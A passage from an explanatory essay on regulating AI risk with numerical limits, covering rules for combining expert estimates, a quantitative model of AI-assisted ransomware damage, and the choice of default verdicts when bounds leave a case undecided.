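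Both rules also require the experts to have independent evidence. Suppose ten experts are each 2% certain of a catastrophe and otherwise ignorant. Their combined belief is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.18, which violates a limit of 0.10, even though each expert's belief alone would leave the case undecided. If all ten have read the same articles, the calculation counts the same evidence ten times.

For experts who interpret the same evidence differently, Lohn suggests *logarithmic pooling*, which raises each expert's figures to a power, multiplies them together, and rescales the results to add up to one. With equal weights and no ignorance, it combines the 15% and 20% into about 17%. The verdict is then "violate", whereas Dempster's rule gives "comply".

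An analyst can also discount the experts. If each is 30% reliable, the triplets that had no ignorance become [0.045, 0.255, 0.70] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.70]. Dempster's rule then gives bounds of 0.078 and 0.58, and Yager's gives 0.076 and 0.59. The rules nearly agree because little conflict is left, and the case is undecided under both. But the analyst had to choose the 30%, and under Dempster's rule that choice alone changed the verdict from "comply" to "undecided".

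### When the two numbers are not bounds

Lohn warns that belief and plausibility are not always lower and upper bounds on a probability, particularly when they come from combining conflicting evidence. This matters for a verdict of "comply", which relies on the upper bound. The 0.042 from Dempster's rule is lower than either expert's own figure, so if either expert is right, the verdict is wrong.

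The 0.32 in the other version has a similar problem. If one expert shows that the probability is at least 0.15 and another that it is at least 0.20, together they have shown only that it is at least 0.20. If the tolerated probability were 0.25, the combined belief of 0.32 would mean a violation, but the lower bound of 0.20 would leave the case undecided.

Dempster's rule makes more sense for combining witness testimony. In Lohn's courtroom example, a witness who is 80% reliable accuses a man of murder. The testimony supports 80% belief in the man's guilt, but the other 20% isn't evidence of his innocence, because an unreliable witness may still be right. A second, independent witness who accused the same man would add to the belief in his guilt, whereas two estimates of the same probability don't reinforce each other in this way.

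A regulator who needs real bounds could keep every probability that at least one expert considers possible. For the two experts without ignorance, that range is 0.15 to 0.20, which violates a limit of 0.10. The range contains the true value as long as one of the experts is right. However, a single extreme answer can determine a bound. The sceptical and concerned groups in the extinction study would produce a range from 0.001 to 0.25, so the verdict would be undecided for any limit between those values.

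Lohn concedes that no rule of combination is always best and that some lead to paradoxes. He also admits that the experts are still trying to "quantify the unknowable", and that they have had less practice with belief and plausibility than with probability. His main aim is to help people think and talk more clearly about risk. A disagreement between two rules is useful for that purpose because it shows where the experts conflict, but in a legal procedure it would give the losing side an obvious ground for appeal.

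### Calculating the damage step by step

Researchers led by the organisation SaferAI break the risk down into parts that experts can estimate more easily. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply this approach to nine kinds of cyberattack, using the formula:

expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per successful attack

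One of the nine is ransomware against small and medium-sized companies, in which criminals steal and encrypt a company's data and demand payment. Murray and colleagues assume that, without AI, 10 criminal groups would each make 200 attempts a year. An attempt has to succeed at nine uncertain steps, such as breaking in (60%), running malicious code (50%) and spreading to other machines (65%). Multiplying all nine probabilities gives each attempt a 6.4% chance of success. With damage of about $0.8 million per successful attack, the expected total damage is about $102 million a year.

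Experts then estimate how each factor would change if the attackers had an AI model that could solve particular tasks from two hacking benchmarks. Nine human experts did this for the ransomware case. Murray and colleagues also used language models to simulate experts for all nine kinds of attack. A Monte Carlo simulation of the ransomware case, with 100,000 draws from the simulated experts' ranges, gave these results.

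| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| best models of late 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| a model that can do all the benchmark tasks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The 95th percentile is about 200 times the 5th in the first row and almost 100 times in the second. Even these ranges may be too narrow, because the human experts expected much larger increases from AI, in some cases more than ten times as large, and their estimates had a longer upper tail.

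The AI of late 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine cases and lowered it in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might hinder the attackers, but they also gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the average. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general method and describes related work. For example, Righetti and Halstead estimate how much the probability of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would rise if AI enabled an additional 10% of science undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. Wisakanto and colleagues sort each risk into broad probability bands, each covering a factor of ten or more. Such a band resembles a pair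 of bounds, and a result would be undecided if its band contained the tolerated probability.

### Would these results support a verdict?

The ransomware study reports its results mainly as multiples of the damage without AI, rather than as verdicts against a limit. Suppose a regulator applied a limit of $1 billion a year to the expected damage from this type of attack. The 95th percentile for late 2025 is $1.75 billion, so the probability of exceeding $1 billion is more than 5%, and a regulator who tolerated at most a 5% chance would find a violation.

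This method can never leave a case undecided, because the simulation picks an expert at random for each draw, which merges the experts' views into one distribution. If one expert's figures imply a 1% probability of exceeding the limit and another's imply 17%, the merged probability is 9%, and the case complies if the regulator tolerates 10%. Keeping the two experts separate would give bounds of 1% and 17%, which fall on either side of 10%, so the case would be undecided. The existing simulation could do this with little extra work.

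In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop of 22 experts where a similar question came up about combining whole risk models. They suggest running several models and averaging the results, as weather forecasters do, but also point out that differences between models show which assumptions matter most. For a verdict of comply, violate or undecided, the lowest and highest results would be more useful than the average.

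A more serious difficulty is that models built from selected scenarios leave out everything else that could go wrong. Jackson and colleagues therefore suspect that many of these models give only lower bounds on the total risk, whereas setting thresholds requires upper bounds. A model that gives only a lower bound could show that the risk exceeds a limit, but not that the risk is within it.

Even the ransomware study's lower bound is doubtful, because Murray and colleagues assume that attackers get past the AI developer's safeguards and that defenders don't improve their methods. Both assumptions raise the estimate, so it may be too high for the attacks it covers, even if it is too low for cybercrime as a whole.

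Dependence between the factors adds to the uncertainty. According to Jackson and colleagues, most current models treat the factors as independent, although an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Ten factors form 45 pairs, and nobody has the data to estimate 45 correlations. The ransomware study partly addresses this. For each draw, it takes all the factors from the same expert and links them to the same benchmark scores.

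### Proposals for numerical limits

Murray and colleagues cite aviation as a model in their paper on the general method. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Murray and colleagues argue that calculating AI risks would make comparable limits possible. Their example is a claim, made with 90% confidence, that expected damage will exceed $1 billion a year above a certain benchmark score.

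California's SB 53 sets a limit value but no tolerated probability. As Jackson and colleagues summarise it, the law covers risks that "could plausibly contribute" to events with more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. If "plausibly" meant what it means in evidence theory, the law would cover almost any capable model, because the evidence can rarely rule out such a contribution completely.

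Jackson and several of the same colleagues have also proposed defining thresholds with a *Bayesian network*, a diagram that links events by conditional probabilities. If the calculated probability crossed the threshold, it would trigger a response such as an audit or a pause in deployment. The network can include defences as well as attacks, but standard networks can't represent feedback, such as attackers changing their methods in response to a new defence.

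### Harms that nobody has listed

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) object that analysts can't assign probabilities to AI catastrophes because they can't list the possible events. Doctors who worry that a new drug damages the liver know what liver damage looks like and only need to find out how often it occurs. But some of the worst outcomes of the most advanced AI may be ones nobody has imagined.

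Carpenter and colleagues propose a procedure modelled on American terrorism insurance. Under a federal programme, insurers have had to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a specific street corner in Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a Tuesday. For AI, one team would write similarly detailed scenarios and insurers would independently estimate their probabilities and costs. Repeating this would gradually identify harms that nobody had imagined before. They expect the procedure to curb excessive pessimism as well as complacency, but admit that it can't remove the uncertainty completely.

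Their objection weakens the case for "comply" more than the case for "violate". Evidence theory can represent unlisted harms as mass that adds to the plausibility of a catastrophe (the upper bound) but not to the belief (the lower bound). If that mass is larger than the tolerated probability, the upper bound is too high for compliance, even if the listed scenarios are harmless. Nobody can measure the mass on unlisted harms, so a cautious analyst might have to leave the upper bound at 1. Enough evidence about listed harms can still establish a violation.

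Nobody can check the finished models against a record of past disasters either. Jackson and colleagues propose testing individual parts of the models, for instance with controlled trials that measure how much AI helps a novice hacker with a particular task. Such trials can correct one factor in a calculation, but they can't reveal a scenario that is missing from the model.

### What a rule would have to fix

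A regulator who still wanted to try a three-valued rule would have to settle at least the following points before seeing any results. The right-hand column gives an invented example.

| What the rule must fix | Example |
|---|---|
| Harm | an incident with more than 50 deaths that would not have happened without the model |
| Period | one year from release |
| Tolerated probability | 1 in 10,000 |
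| Who computes the bounds | an independent body, starting from the developer's risk model |
| Default while undecided | release under safeguards |
| Deadline | six months |
| Interim conditions | monitoring, incident reports, no release of a more capable version |

The harm and period that a limit covers can be enough to decide the verdict. In one study that Lohn cites, the median superforecaster (a person with an excellent forecasting record) put the probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 at 0.0038. That is roughly 5 in 100,000 a year over about 75 years. The estimate complies with a limit of 1% by 2100 but violates a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year.

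The rule also has to specify whether it limits the risk from each model or from the whole industry. If 20 models each have a 1 in 10,000 probability of causing the harm, the probability that at least one of them does can be as high as 1 in 500. A limit for each model would let this total grow with every release, while a limit for the whole industry would require somebody to divide it among the companies.

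The body that computes the bounds would need a fixed method of choosing experts and combining their answers, because Lohn's example shows that the same two answers can lead to any verdict. Some participants in the workshop thought that developers should supply a basic risk model and outside evaluators should check and extend it. Jackson and colleagues add that an organisation should not audit a developer it provides services to. This separation would matter because either side may gain from bounds that are too wide or too narrow. Jackson and colleagues also see a danger of circularity in simulated experts, since an AI model would help judge the risk of systems like itself.

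Developers know most about their own models but may be afraid to report a danger before they have a remedy. The workshop participants suggested legal protection for companies that disclose such risks in good faith.

A deadline stops a case from staying undecided forever, but it can't be the only reason to review a model. The workshop participants generally favoured updating risk models when the evidence changes substantially, for example after a new type of attack, a new test result or the discovery that an assumption was wrong. A rule could reopen a case for the same reasons, even after a verdict of "comply".

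### Three defaults

The default would probably decide most cases. Without a past catastrophe, the record alone gives a lower bound of zero, so under a default of "proceed" a regulator could rarely stop a model before the first catastrophe. Under a default of "stop", the possibility of unlisted harms could keep the upper bound too high for almost any capable model to be allowed. Under either default, changing the tolerated probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 might make no difference.

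An example shows what each default could cost. Suppose halting a release costs $200 million in lost benefits, a catastrophe would cost $100 billion, and the probability of a catastrophe is between 0.0005 and 0.01. Halting is then cheaper than releasing if the probability is above 0.002, which falls between the bounds. Suppose also that safeguards cost $20 million and prevent four-fifths of catastrophes.

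| Default | Expected cost | Mistake it risks | Likely supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| stop | $200 million | blocking an acceptable model | campaigners for binding "red lines"; people who fear irreversible harm |
| proceed under safeguards | $30 million to $220 million | relying on safeguards that fail | large developers that already have safeguards |
| proceed | $50 million to $1 billion | releasing an unacceptable model | developers of freely downloadable models; governments worried about falling behind rivals |

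The last column is an inference from what each group stands to gain or lose. A company that lets anybody download its model can't monitor how people use it, so it would find the middle default hard to meet. Large developers already treat doubtful models roughly as that default requires, and making it compulsory would burden their smaller competitors more.

In this example, safeguards are far cheaper than stopping if the risk is low and only slightly more expensive if it is high. That advantage depends on how well the safeguards work. If they prevent only half of all catastrophes, the expected cost is between $45 million and $520 million, and stopping becomes much more attractive to a cautious regulator. The regulator should therefore assume the lowest effectiveness consistent with the evidence.

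In expected cost, a certain loss of $200 million also equals a 0.2% chance of losing $100 billion. But a regulator can lift an unnecessary halt after a few months and can't undo a catastrophe, and nobody can put a convincing price on extinction. The case for stopping is therefore stronger when the harm is harder to reverse. For damage that insurance could cover, such as most ransomware attacks, the figures in the table are a more reasonable guide.

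A rule could combine two of the defaults by allowing a release under safeguards for six months and then requiring a halt unless the upper bound has fallen far enough. The developer would have a strong reason to collect evidence early, and the public would not have to rely on temporary safeguards indefinitely. But the deadline has to leave enough time for a study that could settle the case. Otherwise, the rule would amount to a delayed ban, and the regulator might as well decide at the start whether to impose one.
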